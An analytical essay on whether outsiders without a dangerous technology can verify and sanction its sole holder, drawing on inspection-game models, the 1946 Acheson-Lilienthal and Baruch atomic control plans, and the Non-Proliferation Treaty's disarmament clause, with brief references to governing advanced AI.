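# Exclusive authority over dangerous technologies, and whether outsiders without the technology can check it

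## The argument for exclusive authority, and what an outside check needs

Some technologies can do so much harm that governments try to limit them to very few holders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. People now propose similar arrangements for the most capable AI systems. Under each arrangement, one body or a small group has the technology and decides what to do with it, and everyone else has to live with the decision.

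In an arrangement sometimes called "capability-gated authority", though the term is not settled in any field, only a body that has a dangerous capability may use it or decide about it, and others may not acquire it. That body is the holder, and it usually gets its exclusive right in return for keeping certain rules, called conditions. A checker is an outside party that tries to find out whether the holder keeps the conditions, and a sanction is whatever outsiders can do to a holder that breaks one.

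### The argument and where its weight lies

The case for such an arrangement starts from a dilemma. If many hold a dangerous capability, one of them may misuse it, out of malice or carelessness. If one body holds it, nobody of equal strength is left to restrain that body. Defenders of exclusive authority accept the second danger and try to manage it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

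1. The capability is too dangerous to spread.
2. One holder is safer than many.
3. The holder accepts conditions in return for its exclusive right.
4. Outsiders can detect breaches of those conditions and punish them.
5. So the exclusive right is acceptable.

Premise 4 carries most of the weight. Without it, premise 3 describes a promise that the holder can drop whenever it likes.

Premise 2 also depends on premise 4. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten holders each have an independent 1% chance per year of misusing the capability. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A single holder with the same 1% chance is far safer, but its chance of misuse may rise because it has no rivals to fear. If it rises above 9.6%, ten holders would be the better choice. The break-even point is lower if misuse by a single holder does more damage because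 nobody can respond to it. An outside check is supposed to keep the single holder's chance of misuse low, so anyone who doubts premise 4 has reason to doubt premise 2.

### Observing, judging, sanctioning

Premise 4 combines three tasks: observing what the holder does, judging whether it amounts to a breach, and sanctioning the breach. Arms controllers make a similar division. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. Enforcement is separate, and verification cannot substitute for it.

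Outsiders can sanction the holder of a technology without having the holder's technical skill. A country that cannot enrich uranium can still stop buying another country's oil, and a judge who cannot program can fine a software company. Outsiders need power over something the holder wants and enough agreement among themselves to use that power.

Observing takes some skill, but instruments can supply much of it. Seismometers detect underground nuclear tests, and the people who run them don't need to know how to build a bomb. Access is usually the bigger obstacle. The UNIDIR handbook describes "managed access", in which the inspected party may cover equipment, switch off certain computers and admit inspectors only to designated areas. Treaty partners normally accept intrusive inspections because each wants the same access to the others. A sole holder lacks that motive because the checker has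 no comparable facility to open in return.

The checker's ignorance matters most in judging. If the American planners of 1946 were right that atomic inspectors must know as much as the operators, premise 4 conflicts with premise 1, because a checker with all of the holder's knowledge is close to being a second holder. Judging also takes more than skill, because other people have to believe the verdict. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" charges that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The United States had plenty of experts but failed to persuade many of its allies, who concluded that it could not keep its evidence straight.

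The skill needed to judge whether a condition has been met depends largely on what the condition is about. A landlord's lease might forbid dogs and require safe wiring. The rule on dogs calls for an activity check, to find out whether something happened. Dogs bark, shed hair and need walking, so a neighbour who knows nothing about dogs can report one. The rule on wiring calls for a property check, to find out whether a thing is as claimed. Unsafe wiring can look the same as safe wiring until it causes a fire. The landlord needs an electrician, the electrician needs to get behind the plaster, and whoever did the work knows best where the shortcuts are.

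Outsiders without the holder's skill have a much better chance of checking an activity, such as opening a uranium mine or running a very large AI training job, than a property, such as whether an object is a real warhead or whether an AI model is safe. This is because large activities consume power, materials and labour that outsiders can count.

Compliance is harder to check when a rule forbids an activity only if it has a certain purpose. Roberts notes that treaties on biological weapons permit defensive work and ban offensive work, and that the boundary between them is unclear. An inspector may be able to establish that a laboratory grows a pathogen and still not know what the pathogen is for. The people who write the rules can make checking easier by banning an act whatever its purpose, but such a ban also catches harmless cases.

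### When cheating does not pay

Even if a checker can observe and judge reasonably well, the holder may not keep its conditions. Its choice depends on what it stands to gain and lose, which a branch of game theory studies. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace this field to 1960s work on arms control and survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

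The simplest model, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out, needs three quantities. A holder that keeps its conditions gets zero. A breach that nobody detects brings it a gain G. A breach that the checker detects brings it a loss L. If the probability of detection is p, the holder's expected result from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this is below zero when

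p > G / (G + L).

When G equals L, the checker must catch more than half of all breaches. When L is nine times G, it must catch more than 10%. As L approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%. For example, when L is one ninety-ninth of G, the threshold is 99%.

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections in Munich. A passenger who dodges the fare saves the fare if no inspector comes, and pays the fine in its place if one does. The formula then reduces to the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors must check one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied this rule in the 1990s, yet the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before the check began. The p in the formula is therefore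 the chance of catching someone who has studied the checker and is trying to get past it, which can be much lower than the average rate of checks.

L is the harder quantity to secure. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless the consequences outweigh the gains. In the 1961 article that Roberts revisits, he added that a violator can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A dangerous capability helps with all three. Few governments will blockade a state that can answer with nuclear weapons, and few will shut down a company whose product runs their own hospitals and armies. The same capability that makes G large also makes L small, and both effects raise the threshold. If the holder comes out ahead even after others catch it, L is negative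 and G / (G + L) is greater than one, so no inspection system can deter the holder, however good its instruments.

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. "Restorative" measures only bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. A violator who expects nothing worse is playing what Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even", which is the case L = 0 in the formula. Only "punitive" measures, which leave the violator worse off than before, make L positive. Iklé wrote that these require a double sacrifice from the injured party, which has to spend more on defence and also risk a sharper arms race.

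It is often unclear who would volunteer for that. Roberts observes that the Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The holder of a very dangerous capability may be easier to check in this respect than an ordinary treaty violator, because misuse of the capability would threaten nearly everyone, but nearly everyone would also be afraid of the holder.

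Checkers can also reduce G, the gain from cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) models inspections as affecting both the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. A cheater who has to hide works more slowly, on a smaller scale and with fewer people, and so gains less.

If the checker wrongly accuses an innocent holder with probability a, and each false accusation does the holder harm F, then honesty is worth less and the threshold rises to (G + aF) / (G + L). The rise is modest for a decent instrument. If G = L, the false alarm rate is 20% and F is half of L, the threshold moves from 50% to 55%. Avenhaus finds that false alarms also hurt the checker. A checker who believes that the holder is honest would therefore rather skip the inspection, and a holder who expects this would rather cheat. His remedy is for the checker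 to announce a binding inspection policy in advance. In that version of the game, honest behaviour is stable again.

Political scientists have long objected that such models treat every state as a potential cheat. Avenhaus answers that to show that honesty is the best choice, one has to work out what dishonesty would bring. I think a better objection is that some breaches are not chosen by anyone, such as a leak from a laboratory or a mistaken belief that a system is safe. Threats do little about these, so the checker has to find them for someone to repair, whatever the values of G and L.

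### Catching it in time

Even a perfect detector may be useless if it reports a violation a year late. Paul Nitze, who negotiated on nuclear missiles for the United States in the 1980s, gave the standard statement of this point. He said effective verification means detecting any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford, 2009, *FMCT Verification*).

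Breakout time is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which others can no longer undo it. The timing condition is then:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The game theory paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a concept closely related to this, the "critical time", which is the longest a checker can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses a similar quantity called "conversion time". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes its definition as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. This excludes transport to the conversion plant and final assembly.

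When the gains from cheating build up slowly, late discovery can still deter it. Avenhaus models a year that ends with an inspection certain to find any breach, while the cheater's gain grows in proportion to the time the breach goes undetected. If the penalty exceeds a full year's gain, the final inspection is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty is a quarter of a year's gain, a breach becomes worthwhile after three months undetected, so the checker also needs inspections during the year. Breakout is harder to deter because the penalty stops working after a certain date, so p has to mean the probability of detecting a breach early enough to act.

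An invented example shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose breakout takes twelve months and outsiders need five months to agree on a sanction and apply it, which leaves seven for detection. Inspectors visit every six months, with an 80% chance each time of finding a violation under way. A holder that starts the day after a visit faces one inspection in those seven months, so p is 0.8, and the holder is deterred only if L is more than a quarter of G. With visits every three months, it faces two inspections. If the inspectors' misses are independent, p rises to 0.96, and L need only exceed one twenty-fourth of G. But if the outsiders take two months longer to agree, detection must come within five months, and p is zero with six-monthly visits because the holder can start just after one and the next comes too late.

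Response time deserves as much attention as detection time, and seems to get less. In a working paper for the arms control project Deep Cuts, Edward Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal proposes three questions for deciding whether a treaty is effectively verifiable, one of which is whether any remedy can reverse the damage in time.

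What counts as a significant violation also depends on how many weapons a country already has. Ford points out that if China had between 200 and 300 warheads, the material for another 30 would not upset the balance with other nuclear powers. For a country with no warheads, enough material for one or two is already significant. As Secretary of State, James Baker added to Nitze's standard that a checker should detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

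Capability-gated authority always faces a further difficulty that arms control treaties mostly do not, because the holder already has the capability. A country that has agreed to go without a weapon must build one before it can misuse it, which takes time. If the only condition on the holder is "do not misuse it", breakout time may be minutes, and no inspector can act that fast. Conditions that outsiders hope to enforce must therefore cover earlier preparations that take weeks or months, or else some component that the holder needs must stay in other hands.

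### Whether a working check would be enough

Even if all four premises hold, the step to "acceptable" needs a moral argument. Holders are usually experts, but inferring authority from expertise is what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he gives the example of a doctor who may know exactly which procedure a patient needs, but whose right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to the political authority over them, and in his view expertise cannot substitute for that consent. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a short reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he argues that if whoever is right may rule, then Catholics may rule everyone provided that Catholicism is true. Estlund holds that a claim to expertise supports authority only if it is acceptable across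 a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones.

Jason Brennan defends rule by the well-informed with an argument that also suits capability-gated authority. As quoted in Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan grants that expertise is not sufficient reason to hold power over others, and rests his case on the incompetence of the people he would exclude. Premise 1 has the same form, since it concerns the danger of wide possession rather than the wisdom of the holder. If the danger is real, this justifies keeping the capability from others. It leaves open why this particular body should hold it, and what the holder may do to everyone else once it has no competitors.

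Outsiders must also be able to assess the claim to expertise. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* sets out the argument that an expert's directives are pointless if people find it as hard to identify the expert, or to work out what the directives require, as to judge the matter themselves. An outside check could help by producing evidence about the holder that people with very different opinions can accept.

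Philip Pettit's objection is more demanding because it applies even to a holder who behaves perfectly. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". He imagines a person who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person passes through only because the doorkeeper allows it, which Pettit calls standby control. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), he makes the same point about the American colonists, who held that the subjects of a kindly master were still subjects.

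On this view, a holder that publishes everything and harms nobody still dominates the people around it unless they can challenge its decisions and enforce the result. Observing and judging the holder do not help much without the third task, sanctioning it. But a body strong enough to punish the holder can also abuse its strength, which is why the republican tradition that Pettit draws on has always treated the state as both a protection and a danger. The tradition's remedy is to divide power among several offices, limit their terms, and require them to give reasons that others can challenge in courts and legislatures.

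*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies this to AI companies and names three requirements: people outside the company must be able to organise, power over its decisions must be divided, and outsiders need information that does not come from the company. The third is the hardest to meet for a checker who cannot build the technology. It is harder still if political checks work only between roughly comparable minds, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues.

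## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

The idea that a checker must know as much as the people it checks comes from five consultants who advised the US State Department in early 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. The previous November it had joined Britain and Canada in calling for international control of atomic energy, arguing that there was no defence against the bomb and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it for long. In January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals, and the American delegate would need a plan to present.

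Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. The committee gave most of the work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The board's other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three business executives, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March 1946.

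### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants first considered a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it. They abandoned the idea because peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A country that mines uranium and uses it in a reactor to generate electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Inspectors would be watching lawful work and guessing its purpose.

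In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants concluded that the controlling body must understand the operations as thoroughly as the operators do. Nobody can search intelligently for a device whose working principle they have never heard of, and an operator who plans to cheat will keep useful discoveries secret. For example, the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb were gigantic and used enormous amounts of electricity, so an inspector in 1946 would have looked for gigantic buildings with heavy power lines. The consultants expected such plants to stay big, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later did the same work in much smaller buildings with much less power.

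The consultants also doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors, since the job would consist of policing, auditing and looking for bad faith. One estimate was 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by pushing a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to read meters, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also expected suspicion to keep growing, since a government that distrusts its neighbour has a reason to start its own secret programme.

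Part of this has not held up, because people turned out to be willing to do the dreary work of inspection. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, points out that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were professional inspectors, not the researchers the consultants had in mind. The argument about unknown processes is harder to dismiss, because an inspector who misses a new process will not know he missed it.

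### Making the act itself the violation

The consultants instead proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations and giving it to a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, and run all the plants that separate uranium-235 or make plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Under licence, governments and companies could still run small research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate electricity, using "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The Authority would replace the United States as the holder of the technology and would also police everyone else.

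This makes policing much easier. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore goes. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is itself a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light", and inspectors need no evidence of what the owner plans to do with the ore. The same applies to a reactor that makes plutonium. The consultants' plan let inspectors check for an activity instead of judging its purpose, but it also banned mines and reactors that would have done no harm.

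*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds, in its chapter on the Authority's functions, that a secret programme would have to go through many forbidden steps between the mine and the bomb, and that nobody could hide them all. Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb programme has five steps and outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing each one. Under a treaty that bans only the last step, a cheater has a 70% chance of avoiding being caught, because the first four steps are legal and noticing them doesn't prove a violation. If all five steps are illegal and the chances are independent, the cheater's chance falls to 0.7^5, or about 17%. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a country that is good at hiding mines is probably good at hiding reactors too. A country that seized a working plant would also skip most of the steps.

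As owner and supplier, the Authority would have access to places that a police force could not enter. Leasing fuel to a licensed reactor would give it the right to enter the reactor, and its engineers would visit partly to give advice. It could choose separation methods that are easy to audit, and leave a deposit unmined if the mine would be hard to monitor. To enter a suspicious site where it had no such rights, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to admit the inspectors. The consultants did not say what would happen if the government refused.

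The plan depended on keeping watch over the raw materials, and the consultants believed that uranium and thorium occurred in few enough places for one agency to do so. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the American delegation, thought this would be difficult. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

The plan also required expertise from whoever wrote the rules, even if enforcing them required less. The consultants wanted nationally run power reactors to be built with no place for thorium, but did not explain why. According to Wu, it was still secret that neutrons turn thorium into uranium-233, another possible bomb material. An inspector could have enforced the rule without having heard of uranium-233, but only someone who knew about it could have thought of the rule. This seems to be the sounder part of the claim that only a developer can police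 a technology. Someone who works at the frontier has to keep the list of forbidden acts up to date, and everyone else depends on them to know what to look for.

### Who would check the Authority

The consultants expected a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compares that organ's role to that of the congressional committees that investigate American agencies and approve their budgets. Such committees routinely supervise technical work that their members could not do themselves. The Authority would also recruit staff from many countries, which would presumably make a conspiracy inside it harder to keep secret.

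The consultants relied more on physical arrangements than on guards. They did not expect guards to hold a plant against the country around it, and thought any UN force there would be "little more than a token". The Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, according to a plan written into its charter, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would have plants on theirs. It would also keep its stocks of bomb material small, and denatured or diluted as far as practicable. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the plants would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war.

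Wu quotes one participant's example, in which the ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and take over the plant. Even with scientists on his side, he needs about a year to produce a bomb. Meanwhile the other members go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first. In terms of the timing condition, detection takes almost no time, which leaves nearly the whole year for the response.

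The consultants held that inspectors who know less than the operators are useless, yet they left supervision of the Authority to governments that would know less than it did. The two views are compatible in the case of a seizure, because a government does not need a physicist to learn that soldiers have expelled its citizens from a plant abroad.

Misconduct by the Authority itself would be harder to detect. Its staff might build up more bomb material than the charter allows, skip the denaturing, or pass weapons research to a favoured government. Because only the Authority may lawfully mine uranium, make plutonium and study explosives, evidence of these activities would reveal a violation by anyone else but not by the Authority. Its overseers would have to work out whether it was doing lawful things in an unlawful way, which the consultants had called far harder than spotting a forbidden operation.

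One of the plan's two partial answers to this was openness, since nations would give up their facilities but not their knowledge. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that with the plan in full operation "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". Governments could then hire people who understood what the Authority was doing. But openness would also bring every country closer to being able to make a bomb, and the ban on national weapons research would leave governments behind in the field where they most needed to judge the Authority.

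The other answer was that the Authority would be too weak to pose much of a threat to the countries hosting its plants. It would have no territory or army, and those countries could seize the plants at any time. Countries without a plant would have nothing to seize, though, and the arrangement would fail if the Authority's local staff conspired with the host government.

Outsiders would also have had to trust that denaturing worked. The consultants believed that reversing it would require a difficult and conspicuous effort, though they conceded that new developments might change this. Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, because low-enriched uranium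 cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but no known additive makes plutonium similarly unusable. A government without physicists could not have found the consultants' mistake, and knowing as much as the operators would not have been enough either, because some of the best-informed people in the world had made it.

Even against seizure, the physical balance does not deter every government. If Ruritania seizes the plants on its territory and its neighbours respond by seizing those on theirs, they all start an atomic arms race on equal terms. This response is restorative in Iklé's sense, so it does not deter a government that would be content with such a race.

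### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch and his advisers considered the consultants' scheme only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but replied that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch still wanted penalties, and in his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the treaty fix them in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work.

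Baruch wanted no veto over punishments. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block one. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His reason was that there would be little time to act. He estimated that a country could have a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

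Baruch was right that the plan lacked a penalty, but abolishing the veto would not have supplied one. The Security Council can authorise a war without any country being willing to fight it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically worthless for this reason, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed putting sanctions in the plan, apparently because they thought them unworkable. The Charter already recognised a right of self-defence against armed attack, and an American memorandum suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for one. Abolishing the veto was also awkward for Washington. According to Wu, the United States had supported the veto when the Charter was drafted because the administration would not let others order American forces into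 action.

Baruch also weakened the Authority's exclusive right over raw materials. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership, and his colleague John Hancock argued that a country would never give up mines where uranium was a by-product of something more valuable. The speech therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, in a form that could vary from place to place. The consultants would have recognised that if national companies may mine under licence, the existence of a mine is no longer a warning sign, and inspectors must again check where the ore goes.

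Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | Under the Authority's "dominion", in varying forms | Stay national |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns the product | Stay national |
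| Punishment of violators | Not covered | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, with the veto intact |
| Existing American bombs | Timing left to negotiation | Disposed of once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### Who goes first

The transition, in the bottom row of the table, was the hardest part to settle. The consultants had not wanted to write about it, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up its bombs in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

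The consultants therefore described a transition in stages, beginning with a worldwide survey of raw materials. The American plants and bombs would stay where they were until some later stage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that the United States would still be in a "favorable position" if the effort collapsed partway through.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, understood how the plan must look to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his complaint that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, which were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The plan required them to reveal both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

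During these years the United States would have held the technology with no outside check, because nobody could have forced it to move to the next stage. Baruch's December proposals, the text of which Gromyko sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), let the UN commission decide when a stage was complete, but ten of the commission's twelve members were about to vote with the United States.

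The Soviet sequence had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union was in fact doing so, under a crash programme that Stalin had launched in August 1945. On 25 January 1946, the day after the UN created its commission, he spent about an hour discussing the project with its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov (1946), whose handwritten notes of the meeting survive.

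The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center article by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international control with special inspection bodies to the Soviet programme, and Stalin approved.

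On 30 December the commission adopted its first report, which included the ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported the vote as a triumph for Baruch in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, for the New York Herald Tribune, and described the veto as the only major disagreement. Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies could take everyday decisions by majority. But the report now went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it with the veto it was defending.

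The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, and the two sides turned out to disagree about much more than the veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but no permanently stationed inspectors, and its proposals barely covered undeclared plants. The majority refined its own scheme, and its second report, in September 1947, contained 21 proposals on inspection alone, including rules on when the agency would need a warrant. In one debate the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans cared mostly about what would happen to the nuclear fuel inside, while the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

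The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and that November the talks ended.

### Could a better check have saved it?

Stalin may have wanted a bomb more than he wanted any agreement. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the Soviet crash programme. It also fits Holloway's reading of the cables in the Wilson Center article, that Moscow wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly and needed a coherent alternative to do so.

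Stalin's refusal of the American offer is weak evidence of how he would have answered a fairer one, because the offer required so much of the Soviet Union before the United States gave anything up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Washington had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials saw no hurry to trade away a monopoly they expected to keep for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and could not exploit it quickly without a revolution in extraction methods.

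Baruch's stand on the veto probably mattered less than its fame suggests. It gave the Soviet delegates a respectable argument based on the Charter, and without it they would have had to defend their other objections sooner. But they also rejected international ownership and free access for inspectors, which came from the consultants' original plan or followed from it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even if some of the causes of its failure had been absent, and that clearer policymaking would not have saved it. They stress, among other causes, a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would have let foreigners travel all over the Soviet Union, which its leaders regarded as a fundamental danger. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments, though they note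 that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side.

A better design could have dealt with some of the Soviet fears. Negotiators could have paired the steps, so that the United States handed over a plant or dismantled some bombs each time the Soviet Union opened another region to the survey. They could also have let a body without a built-in American majority decide when a stage was complete. The exposure of Soviet territory would have been much harder to avoid. In 1946, inspectors could spot an illegal mine only from the ground or from an aircraft overhead, so the consultants wanted a permanent right to re-survey any region. American bomber crews could have learned a good deal from the same surveys about where Soviet targets were.

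No method of checking could have removed the American lead in experience. The consultants reassured Americans that telling other nations the theory would not give them the skill that comes from having made atomic weapons. Even if the plan had worked and the United States had scrapped every bomb, its engineers would still have known how to build more, and Soviet engineers would not. If the Authority had then collapsed, the United States would have rearmed first. The Soviet Union could have closed that gap only by building its own bomb, which the plan was meant to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement might have been possible in only a few circumstances, one of which was that the two countries already had equal nuclear and conventional forces.

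## Nuclear-weapon states and inspectors who may not see a warhead

In the 1960s governments settled for roughly what the American consultants had rejected in 1946, a system in which countries kept their own nuclear industries and inspectors watched for signs that material was going into bombs. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire such weapons.

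No clause says that the five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons, but the ban in Article II does not cover them. In return, Article VI commits them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. That article formally binds every member, though only the five have arsenals to give up. Article I also forbids the five to help any non-nuclear state get the bomb.

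Outsiders check the other members far more closely, because Article III makes these states accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency relies on cameras, seals and visits. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts its workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. An inspector doesn't need to know how to build a bomb to notice that uranium is missing from a store or has turned up where there should be none. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each. It is harder to show that a country is hiding nothing. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

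A non-nuclear member that breaks the rules may also suffer for it. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board noted that earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in effect by November 2025. The United States and Israel had also bombed Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards. The bombing made checking harder, and in November the head of the IAEA (2025) was still asking Iran for access to the damaged sites and to its enriched uranium.

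### A promise without a judge

Nothing similar exists for Article VI. Anyone can see whether the five nuclear-weapon states are negotiating, and in 2026 they were not. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired that February. The Arms Control Association writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits or reductions, and that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

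Whether this is a legal breach is much less clear. Article VI contains no number of warheads, no deadline and no procedure for deciding whether a state has complied. Cuts to an arsenal don't show whether a government has negotiated, and a government can negotiate for decades without making any. "Good faith" depends on what the negotiators intend, which outsiders can only guess. All five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, yet the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York* allows that this may still be legal, because the article sets no timetable or form for disarmament. A promise to have fewer than 1,000 warheads by a given date would have been easier to judge, but the non-nuclear states cannot now add one on their own, because Article VIII requires all five nuclear-weapon states to approve any amendment.

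In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, which had suffered from extensive nuclear testing, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Six of them had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction and did not consent to these cases, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, an account by the law firm Fietta. That left the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, of which only Britain belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

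In the British case, the ICJ did not decide whether Britain had broken its promise. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that it can hear a case only if the two states already have a dispute. It held that a dispute exists only if the accused state was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other state opposed its views, and it found that the evidence did not show that Britain met this test. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were not meeting their legal obligations, but Britain did not attend, and the speech mentioned no particular British conduct. The judges also held that filing the lawsuit could not create the dispute. They split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the matter in Britain's favour. Vice-President Yusuf dissented, arguing that the court's earlier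 judgments did not support a test of awareness.

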